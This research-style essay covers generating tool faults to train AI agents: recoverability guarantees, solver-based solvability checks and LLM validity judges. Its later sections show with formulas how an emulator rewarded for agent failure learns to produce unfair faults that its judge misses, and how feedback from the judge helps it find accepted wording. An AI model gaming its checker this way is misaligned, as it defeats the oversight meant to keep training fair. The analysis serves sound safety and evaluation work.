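Searching for prompts or faults that defeat the agent, without changing the emulator's weights, has the same problem as training the emulator. Choosing the most damaging candidate also favours impossible faults.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to write mazes, obstacle courses and driving scenarios as computer programs. In each round, the model produces several variations on the current environment, and the system keeps the one in which the existing agents do worst. If each variation has a 5% chance of being impossible, a batch of ten will contain at least one impossible environment 40% of the time. Agents can't score lower on any other candidate, so the system will keep the impossible environment or one on which they score equally badly. The next round starts from that environment, and its variations may inherit the flaw.

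Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that environments written without constraints can be infeasible. They restrict the model to predefined functions that ensure a solution exists, so their experiments don't show how quickly an unrestricted search would start producing infeasible environments. The search in AgentNoiseBench also has to keep the task solvable.

### Limits on the number of faults

Capping the number of faults helps only if every fault within the cap is recoverable. In the refund example, a limit of one broken tool rules out fault C, because the agent has two lookups. It still allows the emulator to disable the refund call for the whole task, and no agent can issue a refund without that call. A stricter limit of one faulty response still allows fault E, where the refund call times out and the agent can't tell whether the money has moved.

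Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop while an adversary pushed on its joints. Over the first 300 rounds, they gradually raised the limit on the adversary's force from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it, and then stopped restraining the adversary. The robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The limit worked only while it was low enough to keep the task possible. To set such a limit for tool faults, a designer would have to know beforehand which faults make a task impossible, and these differ from task to task.

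### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured this drift in a trained tool emulator. *GenEnv* is the closest system because it trains its environment simulator, but its reward favours a target success rate, so impossible tasks score badly. Most training on actual tool faults picks them at random or from a fixed list, with no emulator that could drift.

Given the arithmetic, the reward almost certainly favours impossible faults. How fast a language model would learn to produce them is unknown, and probably depends on how often it suggests outages before training. Tracking the agent's success rate wouldn't be enough to find out, because the rate falls when faults become harder as well as when they become impossible. Finding out would require training an emulator on the failure reward, saving its faults at regular intervals and counting how many left the agent a way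 to recover.

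## Building in a way to recover and checking that it works

Rewarding an emulator for making the agent fail doesn't encourage it to generate recoverable faults, so the designer has to ensure that recovery is possible. The designer can restrict the faults so that a path to success always remains. Alternatively, the designer can let the emulator generate any fault, run an agent on the faulty task, and keep the fault only if that agent succeeds.

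### Faults that leave a path open

BENCH2ROBUST, the framework that Chen and colleagues built for adding tool faults to existing benchmarks, takes the first option. An ordinary program injects its faults, so no emulator is involved. At the start of each attempt, the program fixes what kind of recovery will work. In one scenario every tool stays in service and the agent meets only random faults, so retrying is enough. In another, the program finds a group of tools that can stand in for one another on this task and blocks one of them for the whole attempt, so the agent has to switch. (A third scenario blocks every path, to expose the agent to cases where it should stop.)

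The program then handles each tool call as follows:

1. If the tool is blocked, the call returns an error and doesn't run.
2. If the attempt has already had five random faults, or this tool has just had two in a row, the call runs normally.
3. Otherwise the program draws at random. The call runs normally with probability 0.60, meets an explicit fault with probability 0.26, and meets a silent fault with probability 0.14.
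4. An explicit fault replaces the call with an error message, and a silent fault alters only the response.

The silent alterations empty an important field, revert a status (from "delivered" to "pending", for example), or shift a number by 10% to 25%. Blocked calls don't count towards the limit of five. Chen and colleagues wanted to separate lasting outages from bad luck, because when faults are purely random, a blind retry can look skilful or a sensible action foolish depending on whether the fault happens to clear.

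For explicit faults, the limits guarantee that, unless the tool is blocked, an agent that repeats a failed call gets through by the third try, and that all the random faults together add at most five calls. The untrained agent averages about 12 steps on fault-free tasks and the limit is 25, so there is usually room for the extra calls.

Silent faults are less straightforward. At most five responses in an attempt are false, so an agent that read the same record eleven times would see the true value at least six times. A false value is therefore recoverable in principle, but the training reward halves the score of an agent that makes the same call three times and cuts it to zero at four. The agent can reasonably check a suspicious value only once or twice before it needs a different lookup, which may not exist.

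The same penalty applies when an agent correctly retries a call after explicit faults. While the limits allow it, a call hits two explicit faults in a row about 7% of the time (0.26 squared). The agent then succeeds on the third try but receives half the reward. A penalty on repetition is reasonable because agents in training easily fall into loops, but it would be fairer not to count calls that returned an error.

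The design also rules out fault E, the hardest kind of timeout, because an explicit fault never lets the call run. Repeating a refund after a timeout is therefore always safe in this world, and an agent could learn to do it without checking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. After a silent fault, however, an agent that repeats a refund could pay twice, because the first refund has gone through even though its confirmation is garbled.

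### How agents fared

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, covering retail, airline and telecom customer service and general tool use. Faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations, by between 1.8 and 46.7 percentage points. The exception was a six-point gain on a set of only 50 tasks. That gain and several of the smaller losses are within the noise. These tests left out the scenario with every path blocked, so the agents failed many tasks that they could have completed.

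The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on 402 retail tasks held out from training. They also tried adding a recovery memory to its prompt. This text lists how often earlier attempts recovered from each error on each tool, which tools can replace which, and some rules for retrying.

| Agent | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, five extra lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
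| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The memory alone helped more than the training alone. But the researchers updated the memory during the test with the grader's verdict on each finished task, and a deployed agent might not get such verdicts. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, which includes the training tasks, freezing the memory lowered the untrained agent's success rate from 41.6% to 37.8%.

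Training and memory also helped with different faults. Memory raised the success rate by 18 to 25 points on timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, where the agent can tell from an error message which advice applies. When tools returned wrong numbers, memory lowered the success rate by 4.6 points, and training then raised it by 10.5.

Changing the limits on random faults made little difference to the untrained agent, which passed 22% to 24% of tasks whether the program could inject three, five or seven faults. The pass rate of the trained agent with memory fell from 52% to 42% as the limits rose. Presumably the limits matter mainly to an agent that keeps trying long enough to benefit from them.

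None of this shows that guaranteed recoverability improves training, because the researchers didn't compare their agent with one trained on the same faults without the guarantee. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Listing the routes before writing the task

Blocking a tool is safe only if another tool can replace it. Chen and colleagues rely on a register of substitutes, and their memory includes a warning for the agent to check that a replacement returns every field it needs. One of the tools they added returns a summary of all the customer's orders instead of the details of one order. If the summary left out a field that the task required, the register would wrongly indicate that the task could still be completed.

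ToolMaze, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues introduced in *When Tools Fail*, reduces this risk by working out each task's solutions before writing the customer's request. A language model assembles a graph from 270 hand-built tools. Each node is a tool call, and each link carries one call's output into another's input. Software lists every valid route through the graph, including those that use registered substitutes. A language model then writes the request, and a second model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone. The researchers discard the task if the two graphs differ.

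Each fault attaches to a group of substitute tools rather than to a particular tool. The first tool in the group that the agent calls fails, and the others keep working. In the refund example, an agent that first tried the lookup by order number would find it down and could use the lookup by email, while an agent that started with email could fall back on the order number. An agent therefore can't avoid the fault by a lucky first choice, but it always has a working lookup left. The simplest tasks have only one route, so a lasting fault blocks it, and the benchmark then counts stopping as success.

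Because Zhu and colleagues know every route, they can also measure wasted effort by comparing the calls an agent makes after a fault with the fewest that would have sufficed. Nine models, warned in the prompt that tools might fail, recovered from 81% of brief explicit faults and 38% of lasting ones. They recovered from about 28% of brief silent faults and about 18% of lasting ones. An agent counted as recovering if it retried, switched or stopped as the case required, even if it didn't finish the task.

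Even when another route is open, an agent needs a reason to switch to it. ToolMaze's silent faults therefore contain something an attentive reader could catch, such as a physically impossible value, an internal contradiction or a missing field. If a tool returned a wrong but plausible price, the same routes would be open, but the agent would have no reason to switch.

Kraishan used a simpler guarantee, in which each fault fires once and every later call works. One flaw is that one of the faults returns a message saying a tool is no longer available, although calling it again would work. Only 39.9% of runs with this fault ended in the same state as the model's fault-free run, compared with 63.3% for pairs of fault-free runs, and no other fault clearly lowered the rate. An agent that believes the message has no reason to try again, so the misleading message, rather than poor recovery skills,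 may explain part of the drop.

### How far a partial rule goes

A rule can also make most faults recoverable, but not all. The best measurement of this effect comes from grid-world games, not tool faults. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) paired levels with tasks. A level is a set of rooms containing doors, keys and other objects, and a task is an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When they drew levels and tasks independently, 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, since a task might involve a red door in a level that had no doors. When they let tasks mention only objects present in the level, the share rose to 83.4%. The remaining pairs were unsolvable for subtler reasons, such as a key that was out of reach.

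An agent trained on independently drawn random pairs solved almost nothing. Adding this rule let the same method solve about 92% of a set of hand-designed test problems and match methods that select their training problems by regret. Those methods gained only one to three points from the rule because they were already filtering out most of the unsolvable pairs.

So random training can tolerate roughly one impossible problem in six. The equivalent rule for tool faults would be to disable only tools that have a substitute on the current task, and a designer who draws faults at random could probably accept the rule's occasional mistakes. Those mistakes matter much more when an emulator is rewarded for making the agent fail, because it would learn to produce the faults that the rule doesn't exclude.

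The remaining gap is hard to close because, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out, guaranteeing that a problem is solvable may require solving it while generating it.

### Checking by demonstration

A reference solver, which may be an agent or a script, can check that recovery works. It attempts the faulty task several times, and the designer keeps the fault if the grader passes at least one attempt. The solver must see only what the agent will see, and every attempt must meet the same fault. A language-model emulator may word its response differently each time, but saving the faulty response, or the rule that produces it, keeps the fault the same across attempts.

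The solver should also try the task without the fault. Otherwise, a designer might blame the fault for failures that have other causes. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, ran agents on a working installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and injected faults into their tool calls. In one group of 32 fault-free runs, GPT-4.1 left the project's files and records in the correct state every time, but met all the task's requirements in only 17. The other 15 runs skipped required reads, among other things.

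The grader should judge each attempt by the task's requirements, not by its resemblance to an earlier run. Kraishan found that 63.3% of pairs of fault-free runs ended in the same state, so a check that required a matching final state would reject more than a third of runs in which nothing had gone wrong.

Even with a sound grader, a solver can fail at a recoverable fault through bad luck. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is

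$$(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 8$, this is $0.9^8$, or 0.43, so the check would throw away 43% of such faults.

| Solver's success rate | Recoverable faults missed in 8 attempts | Attempts needed to miss fewer than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 30% | 6% | 9 |
| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 2% | 85% | 149 |

The number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relationship for training, where a group of rollouts must contain at least one success before the agent can learn anything about a hard task from a pass-or-fail reward.

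### Choosing a solver

Gupta's experiments include an example of a solver too weak for the job. In one condition, the first three attempts to write anything to GitLab fail with a server error and later attempts succeed, so a persistent agent can finish. Across four variants of the experiment, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini never finished in 96 planned runs each, and GPT-4.1 finished in 7 of its 96. In another condition, the agent loses a permission partway through and can't finish, and all three models scored zero.

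Results from the two smaller models could not distinguish the recoverable fault from the impossible one. GPT-4.1's results could, but only over many attempts. It succeeded on the recoverable fault about 7% of the time, so eight attempts would all fail more than half the time. In a separate experiment, a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed at least 17 runs despite bursts of server errors.

Extra attempts don't help if the solver never tries the right thing. The airline agent that never read a reservation back in 30 runs would probably not have done so in 30 more. Using several models is a better remedy, since they are less likely to all miss the same thing. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, had nine models from five families, with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters, attempt every faulty task. They used the attempts to pair successes with failures and draw lessons from the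 contrast, but the same arrangement would suit a solvability check.

When the designer already knows how to recover from the fault, a script takes even less work and needs only one attempt. For fault B, it would try the lookup by order number, switch to the lookup by email, and refund the total it found there. This would also expose a mistake in the register of substitutes. The script must take the amount from the tool's response, because a script with $84 written into it would also pass under fault D.

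### What one success proves

A single success proves that the faulty task is winnable. If the solver had no hidden information, it also proves that some policy wins with probability above zero. The definition of recoverable is stricter and requires a success rate of at least $\lambda$ in every situation that looks the same to the agent.

Luck accounts for part of the difference. If a fault leaves even the best agent a 5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 34% of the time, and the check will accept the fault. Requiring four successes out of eight would exclude nearly all such faults, but it would also reject 81% of the faults that the solver survives 30% of the time, so a strict check needs a strong solver.

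Running more attempts doesn't solve the separate problem of hidden facts. In fault E, the timed-out refund, a solver that always repeats the call will pass every attempt if the emulator treats the money as not having moved. The designer can expose this by running the solver on a second version in which the money did move, so that repeating the call pays the customer twice. Fault D needs a second version in which the lamp really did cost $48. The solver would read the same responses in both versions, so it could be right in both only by chance. This paired test follows from the stricter definition of recoverable, but the designer has to think of the second version.

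No number of successes can establish that a fault is fair. In fault F, the order names another buyer. The check would keep this fault if the solver carelessly paid and reject it if the solver was careful, which is the wrong way to choose training material. To catch the contradiction, a judge, which could be a language model, has to compare the response with the task and ask what a sensible agent would do.

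### Letting the agent or the generator demonstrate

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to an environment with the agent it aims to improve instead of a separate solver. A language model reads the agent's attempts at a task, diagnoses a weakness, and writes a small program that wraps the environment. The wrapper can replay some ordinary actions before the agent starts, block or rewrite the agent's actions, and alter the responses the agent reads. The agent then makes fresh attempts in the wrapped environment. The language model accepts, revises or rejects the change depending on how often and in what way the agent fails.

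The language model is told that an impossible task is as useless as a trivial one. If most attempts run out of time, or all fail because of blocked actions, its next proposal must loosen the restriction rather than add another.

The wrapper leaves the original grader unchanged, so nobody has to trust a newly generated one. Contradictions are still possible, because a wrapper that can alter responses could change the buyer's name on an order while the grader still requires the refund, as in fault F.

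Huang and colleagues tested the method on household games, web browsing, software repair and office work. A wrapper could inject tool faults, but their experiments targeted other weaknesses. The largest improvement came from giving agents written lessons drawn from practice in the wrapped environments. On unfamiliar household tasks, these agents succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for agents with lessons from the original environments. With reinforcement learning, success rose from 81.4% to 87.9% on familiar household tasks but fell slightly from 89.6% to 88.8% on unfamiliar ones. These comparisons measure the whole method, so they don't show how much the fresh attempts contributed.

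The generator can also demonstrate its own task. Liu and colleagues have a model explore an environment, announce a task, complete it, and only then submit the final description. Attempts at the task are then graded against the state it reached. Compared with a version that writes the task without trying it, this raised success from 4.8% to 24.7% for agents in a text-based science game, and from 29.5% to 45.8% for a larger model operating everyday apps. The version without a demonstration also had a less reliable grader, which compared each attempt with the most common result, so the gain can't all be due to the tasks being solvable. These experiments generated whole tasks and included no tool faults.

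For tool faults, a demonstration by the emulator would be much weaker evidence that recovery is possible, because the emulator has access to what it hid. It could "recover" from fault D by refunding $84 because it chose the false $48 itself. The demonstration has to come from a model that has only the information available to the agent.

### A filter on actual tool faults

Dong and colleagues apply a solvability filter to tool faults. They built 557 simulated services with 60 tasks each. For the faults, they extracted 24,510 real errors from 177,700 tool responses logged on nine public benchmarks and sorted them into eight families. They then injected errors that suited the tool being called, drawing evenly from the families so that rare ones were well represented, and kept a faulty task only if it allowed a verified recovery.

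An 8-billion-parameter agent trained with the full method scored 38.4% on AgentNoiseBench's customer-service tasks with disturbed tools, up from 14.1% before that training. Its score without disturbance also rose, from 26.2% to 62.1%. The trained agent kept 62% of its undisturbed score with disturbed tools, compared with 54% for the original model. Most of the improvement therefore came from general competence at the tasks, and a smaller part came from coping better with faults.

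Dong and colleagues removed five components of their method one at a time, but not the filter, so the filter's own contribution is unknown. The filter also covered only the tasks behind the first stage of training, in which the agent imitates successful attempts. The later reinforcement-learning stage used a different pool of tasks, with faults in a minority of the rollouts.

### What a check does to the emulator's reward

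All these systems either draw faults from a list or prompt a generator, except for *Explorer-Zero*, which trains its generator but produces no tool faults. If a designer trained an emulator to cause failures, a demonstration check would change what it learned. Suppose the emulator still earns 1 minus the agent's success rate, but earns nothing for a fault that fails the check, and the agent itself makes eight separate attempts as the solver. A fault that the agent survives with probability $p$ then earns, on average,

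$$(1-p)\left(1-(1-p)^8\right)$$

An impossible fault now earns 0 instead of 1. The average reward peaks at about 0.68, for faults that the agent survives 24% of the time, and falls to 0.15 for those it survives 2% of the time. This would stop the drift towards impossible faults described earlier, and the emulator would earn the most from faults that are hard for the current agent but that it can sometimes survive.

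This reward would still encourage the emulator to generate contradictions that a careless agent sometimes gets past. If the agent ignored the buyer's name in a quarter of its attempts, fault F would receive close to the maximum reward, and each success would make the agent more likely to ignore names in future.

If the solver is strong enough to survive every recoverable fault, the check removes only the unrecoverable ones. The emulator then gets the most reward from recoverable faults that the agent never survives. The agent learns nothing from those either, because all its rollouts fail. The check works as intended, but the reward needs another term to keep the difficulty within the agent's range.

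### The price of each approach

Building in a way to recover limits the faults the emulator can invent. In BENCH2ROBUST's retail tasks, all five added substitutes are lookups, so the program gains no new way to block an action such as a refund while keeping the task solvable. A list written in advance would also miss more inventive faults, such as a lookup that starts reporting prices in cents, with a help page that explains the change. Agents may also learn the rules used to build the faults. If the third call always works, an agent can learn to try three times without learning what to do when retries keep failing.

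Demonstration allows that inventiveness but takes more computing time. With the 16,384 prompts that Yue and colleagues used, eight check attempts per prompt would add 131,072 rollouts, as many as one full pass of their training. The number rises further if the check rejects many faults and the emulator has to replace them. Using the agent's own training rollouts as the check avoids this extra computation, since a group in which every rollout fails would have given the agent no training signal anyway.

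More seriously, demonstration rejects any fault the solver can't yet recover from. The recoverable faults it loses are the hardest ones, which an improving agent will soon need, so a weak solver effectively caps how hard the training can become. Wrongly rejecting a fault still does less harm than letting an unfair one through, because it only narrows the training material, while an unfair fault teaches bad habits.

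Designers can reduce both drawbacks by combining the approaches. The emulator could choose the wording, timing and kind of fault within limits that keep a known recovery path open, and a script could then follow that path to check that it works. Faults outside those limits would go to the stronger and more expensive solvers. Rejected faults are also worth storing, since a later model may show that some were recoverable.

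## Using judges to reject unfair faults

A solver can succeed without noticing a contradiction like the one in fault F, so the designer also needs a judge, usually a language model that reads the fault in context and decides whether it is valid. But an emulator rewarded for defeating the agent is also rewarded for every unfair fault that defeats the agent and that the judge misses.

### What a judge can check

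A judge that reads the order alongside the task can report the mismatched names in fault F. It can also detect that two lookups give different dates for the same order, or that a tool returned an error its documentation rules out.

Deciding which conflicts are unfair is harder. By He and colleagues' standard of evidence, an agent can be expected to catch a silent fault only if it can look up something that contradicts the false value. A judge told to reject every inconsistency would therefore pass the unfair fault D, where every source agrees on $48, and reject the fair, repaired version, where a payment record shows $84. The judge has to work out whether the agent could find the conflict and tell which source is right. To do this, it needs facts hidden from the agent, such as the true price, the change the emulator made and the grader's rule.

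Judges designed for ordinary emulated tools can mistake deliberate faults for emulator errors. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generated 85,447 emulated tools and used a judge to remove those that the emulator handled badly. The judge reads a tool's specification, a test call and the response, and decides whether the response is correct. Of the mistakes it found, 58% were error messages in reply to valid calls. A deliberate timeout also returns an error to a valid call, so this judge would reject most explicit faults. To judge faults, a designer has to tell the judge which departure from normal behaviour is intended.

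Documentation also has gaps. Castellani and colleagues found that specifications often didn't cover how a tool should handle a particular case, so the emulator had to invent the behavior. A judge with the same specification can't use it to check the invented behavior.

### Filters and penalties

A designer can use the judge's verdict as a filter, discarding rejected faults before the agent trains on them, or as a penalty, lowering the emulator's reward for producing them. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses both a filter and a penalty while training one model to write tool-calling tasks and another to solve them, but its experiments include no tool faults.

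*Tool-R0* does most of its validity checks with ordinary code, which confirms that the tool in the reference answer exists, that the answer fills in every required argument, and that the values appear in the user's request. The solver also rates the task's coherence from 1 to 5. All of these results count towards the task writer's reward. After the writer is trained, a filter keeps only tasks on which the solver's repeated answers agree with the reference answer.

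A similar program could check that the true price still appears in some response the agent can obtain, which would exclude fault D. Such a check is hard to exploit on that point, but it doesn't test whether the fault is unfair in other ways.

A filter alone can make the emulator worse. If the emulator learns only from faults that pass, an unfair fault that the judge misses gets the full reward for defeating the agent, while those it catches carry no penalty. Training then makes unfair faults more common, even if the judge seldom misses one. The filter still protects the agent from most of them, but it has to reject more and more of what the emulator produces.

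### A search with a solvability condition

AgentNoiseBench, the test of disturbed tools and users described earlier, searches for the most damaging instructions, $p$, for the model that writes the disturbances, whose weights stay fixed:

$$\max_p \; D\big(A, G(x; p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{solvable}\big(G(x; p)\big) = 1$$

Here $x$ is a clean user message or tool response, $G(x; p)$ is the disturbed version, and $D$ is the resulting drop in the performance of a reference agent $A$. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as $A$. They then tested 24 models with the final instructions and found that accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. That figure combines the effects of disturbed user messages and disturbed tool responses.

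The solvability condition is especially important here because an impossible task would lower o3's performance the most. The paper doesn't explain how the condition is checked. The main text gives only the formula, and the appendix contains further results, sample disturbances and plans for future work. The check could be a judge, a solver, a person or just an instruction to keep the task solvable.

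Some results suggest that it wasn't strict. Outright tool failures did the most damage, cutting GPT-5.2's success on food-delivery tasks from 62% to 29%. GLM-4.6 with its reasoning mode off fell from 41% to 5% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of tool noise to "a complete loss of reasoning evidence". If an agent has lost all the evidence it needs, it can't solve the task. The remaining successes show that some tasks could still be completed, but the 20.8% may include others that no agent could have completed.

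### A search with a validity penalty

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes its validity check in much more detail. Its system, StressSim, generates difficult users rather than tool faults. The simulated customer may be rushed, vague or slow to reveal details, but must still want what the task specifies.

Language models run two kinds of check on a conversation, which counts as valid only if it passes both. The user must supply or confirm every fact the agent needs, without relying on the agent to bring it up first. The user must also sound natural, stay consistent and genuinely pursue the goal, without blocking progress or being too repetitive.

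If the task has $n$ subtasks, the simulated user earns

$$R = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_j - \beta(1 - C)$$

where $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed subtask $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one. The penalty $\beta$ is 5. The best possible reward is therefore 0, for a valid conversation in which the agent completes nothing.

For each task, the search changes the instructions that plan the user's next message:

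1. A language model writes several versions of the instructions.
2. Each version produces one conversation with the agent, which the grader and the judge then score.
3. The language model rewrites the best valid versions, using their scores, the failed subtasks, excerpts from the conversation and any objections from the judge.
4. The new versions are scored in the same way, and the best of the old and new go on to the next round.

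The search runs for four rounds, with 20 conversations per task in total.

Because the share of completed subtasks lies between 0 and 1, any penalty above 1 ranks every rejected conversation below every accepted one. Penalties of 2, 5 and 10 therefore produce the same ranking. Sharma and colleagues still report a small trade-off, with 90% of conversations valid at a penalty of 2 and 98% at 10. On 50 tasks, that is a difference of four conversations, which could easily be due to chance. The size of the scores might also influence the model that rewrites the instructions.

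The researchers compared StressSim with several hand-written difficult users. The "unavailable" user, who asks for services the agent can't provide, was the most damaging of these on MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant booking tasks.

| Agent | User | Agent succeeds in all four of four trials | Conversations valid at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | Standard | 0.532 | 92% |
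| gpt-5.4-nano | Unavailable | 0.044 | 80% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | StressSim | 0.168 | 96% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | Standard | 0.916 | 92% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | Unavailable | 0.160 | 98% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | StressSim | 0.620 | 100% |

With gpt-5.4-nano, the unavailable user did more damage but produced more invalid conversations, which Sharma and colleagues present as a trade-off. The results for gemini-3.8-flash don't fit that account, since the unavailable user did much more damage there and its conversations were almost always valid. The success rates also count only conversations that the judge accepted. Either the search missed a strong strategy that people had already found, or the judge accepts something unfair about the unavailable user.

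StressSim did better on retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It lowered the rate at which gemini-3.8-flash succeeded in all four attempts at a task from 0.320 to 0.100, a larger drop than any hand-written user caused.

### How reliable the reported validity is

Sharma and colleagues describe only one automated validity judge. It scores conversations during the search and produces the reported validity rates. The final measurements use new conversations, so the judge would probably catch an invalid strategy that had passed once by luck, but a strategy that exploits a consistent weakness in the judge would pass both times.

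Two annotators checked the judge's decisions on 100 conversations, of which it had accepted 51 and rejected 49. The published agreement figures imply that one annotator would have rejected 5 of the accepted conversations and accepted 11 of the rejected ones, while the other would have rejected 3 and accepted 5.

Testing the judge on an even mix of accepted and rejected conversations makes it look better at catching invalid ones than it would be in use. The judge accepted about 95% of StressSim's conversations. If the error rates from the even mix held at that acceptance rate, more than half the invalid conversations would get through. Among every 1,000 conversations, the judge would catch 39 invalid ones and miss 93 by one annotator's labels, or catch 45 and miss 56 by the other's.

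Even so, invalid conversations would be too few to explain most of the drop in success rate. On the retail tasks, StressSim lowered gemini-3.8-flash's average success rate from 59% to 38%. If a tenth of the accepted conversations were invalid and the agent failed all of them, those failures would lower the rate only to about 53%. This estimate assumes that the human check reflects StressSim's own conversations, but Sharma and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

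Another result suggests that most of StressSim's conversations were fair. Instructions optimised against gemini-3.8-flash did not lower the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all four attempts, which was 0.304, compared with 0.296 for the standard user. Instructions optimised against GPT-5.6 Sol itself lowered the rate to 0.112. If StressSim had mostly made tasks impossible, both sets of instructions should have worked, whereas a fair but difficult request may expose a weakness that only some agents have.

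The judge could apparently miss a simulated user who asks for more than the assigned goal. The published prompt for judging the user's behaviour includes the conversation but not that goal. The other prompt checks whether the user mentioned the required facts, but not whether the user asked for anything extra. A simulated customer who consistently asked to return one item too many could pass both checks, and a grader that compares the final records would then fail the agent for doing what the customer asked.

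One published conversation shows how hard these judgements can be. The user books a restaurant for Sunday, then asks what time after 16:45 on Monday would work, "like 17:00-ish". The question is meant to be about a train, but the user doesn't mention one, so the agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday. Sharma and colleagues treat this as the agent's mistake. A careful agent would have asked before changing a confirmed booking, but the user's message was seriously misleading. StressSim's design may have contributed, because the component that writes the user's messages receives only a plan for the next message, not the conversation.

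Sharma and colleagues warn that a search like theirs could exploit a judge of task success, so they grade success with code. But the reward also depends on their validity judge, which the search could exploit in the same way.

### When an emulator prefers faults the judge misses

The same reward could be used to train a tool emulator. Suppose the agent always fails under one kind of unfair fault, and the judge misses a fraction $m$ of those faults. This kind earns $-\beta(1-m)$ on average. A fair fault that the agent survives with probability $s$ earns $-s$, provided the judge never rejects it by mistake. The emulator therefore does better with the unfair kind if

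$$\beta(1-m) < s$$

or equivalently if $m > 1 - s/\beta$. The table gives the miss rate above which the unfair fault pays better.

| Penalty | Agent survives the fair fault 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| 5 | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

A penalty of 1 is equivalent to giving rejected faults no reward in the earlier scheme, where the emulator earned 1 minus the agent's success rate. This penalty only weakly discourages unfair faults once the agent becomes good at handling fair ones. With StressSim's penalty of 5 and a fair fault that the agent survives half the time, the judge would have to miss more than 90% of one kind of unfair fault before that kind earned the emulator more reward on average.

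The 90% applies to one kind of fault, not to the judge's average performance. A judge might catch every false outage and every mismatched name, yet always accept a note saying that the shop changed its refund policy this morning. An emulator that tries enough variations will find that note, and training will make it more common. Even a very large penalty won't help if the judge misses every fault of that kind.

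Scoring each candidate on a single conversation is also a weakness, because an unfair candidate then has to get past the judge only once. If the judge misses 10% of unfair candidates of a certain kind and the search tries ten of them, at least one will pass 65% of the time. StressSim's algorithm carries old scores forward without repeating the conversations, so a candidate that passed by chance can survive to the end of the search. Scoring the finalists again would remove most of these candidates.

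### Why high accuracy isn't enough

The SynthTools judge is very accurate on ordinary errors. In tests by Castellani and colleagues, it was right in 680 of 698 cases, or 97%. They checked 200 cases by hand, many of them calls deliberately paired with the wrong response, and found three mistakes.

The other 498 cases are weaker evidence of the judge's ability to catch errors. They were emulated responses to calls with known answers, and about 98% of them were correct. A judge that approved every response would have scored about 98%, slightly better than the actual judge's 97%.

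None of the 698 cases came from an emulator trained to get past the judge, and that kind of training can greatly change the mix of faults. Suppose 99% of an emulator's faults are fair, and the agent survives each of these half the time. The other 1% are unfair, and they always defeat the agent and get past the judge. If the judge never rejects a fair fault, its accuracy is 99%. If the emulator is then rewarded for the agent's failures, with the same weak penalty of 0.1 for straying from the original model as in the earlier example, the same formula gives an unfair share of 60%. The judge's accuracy on the emulator's output falls to 40%, although the judge hasn't changed.

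### The cost of false alarms

Sharma and colleagues consider their judge's false alarms the safer kind of error, because false alarms keep doubtful conversations out of the results. Most of these false alarms concerned missing information. The judge flagged 13 conversations for this, but one annotator agreed about only three of them and the other about only eight.

If the judge is used as a filter, wrongly rejecting fair faults wastes computing time and makes the accepted faults less varied. If its rejections are used as a penalty, these errors also train the emulator to avoid the kinds of faults the judge tends to misread. Suppose the penalty is 5, the agent survives a subtle but fair silent fault 30% of the time, and the judge wrongly rejects that fault 15% of the time. The emulator's average reward for the fault is −1.05 (−0.30 from the agent's successes and −0.75 from the wrong rejections).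 Its average reward for a simple timeout that the agent survives 90% of the time and the judge always accepts is −0.90. The emulator would therefore learn to produce the timeout, even though the agent has little left to learn from it.

False alarms also make unfair faults more rewarding relative to fair ones. If the judge wrongly rejects a fraction $f$ of the fair faults, unfair faults earn more reward once $m + f$ exceeds $1 - s/\beta$. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 5 and a survival rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 20% lowers the threshold for $m$ from 90% to 70%. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because it also applies to the fair faults that the judge wrongly rejects.

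### Making judges harder to exploit

A designer can keep a second judge out of the emulator's reward and use it only for measurement. If the judge in the reward accepts 95% of recent faults and the hidden one accepts 70%, the emulator has probably learned to exploit a weakness in the first judge. The hidden judge should come from a different model family and, ideally, have different information, since two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same unfair faults. The designer also has to avoid choosing between emulators by the hidden judge's verdicts, since that would gradually select for unfair faults that it misses too.

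The designer can also limit how much the emulator learns from each rejection. StressSim passes the judge's objections to the model that rewrites the instructions. This helps the model fix mistakes, but it also helps it find wording that the judge accepts even if the fault is still unfair.

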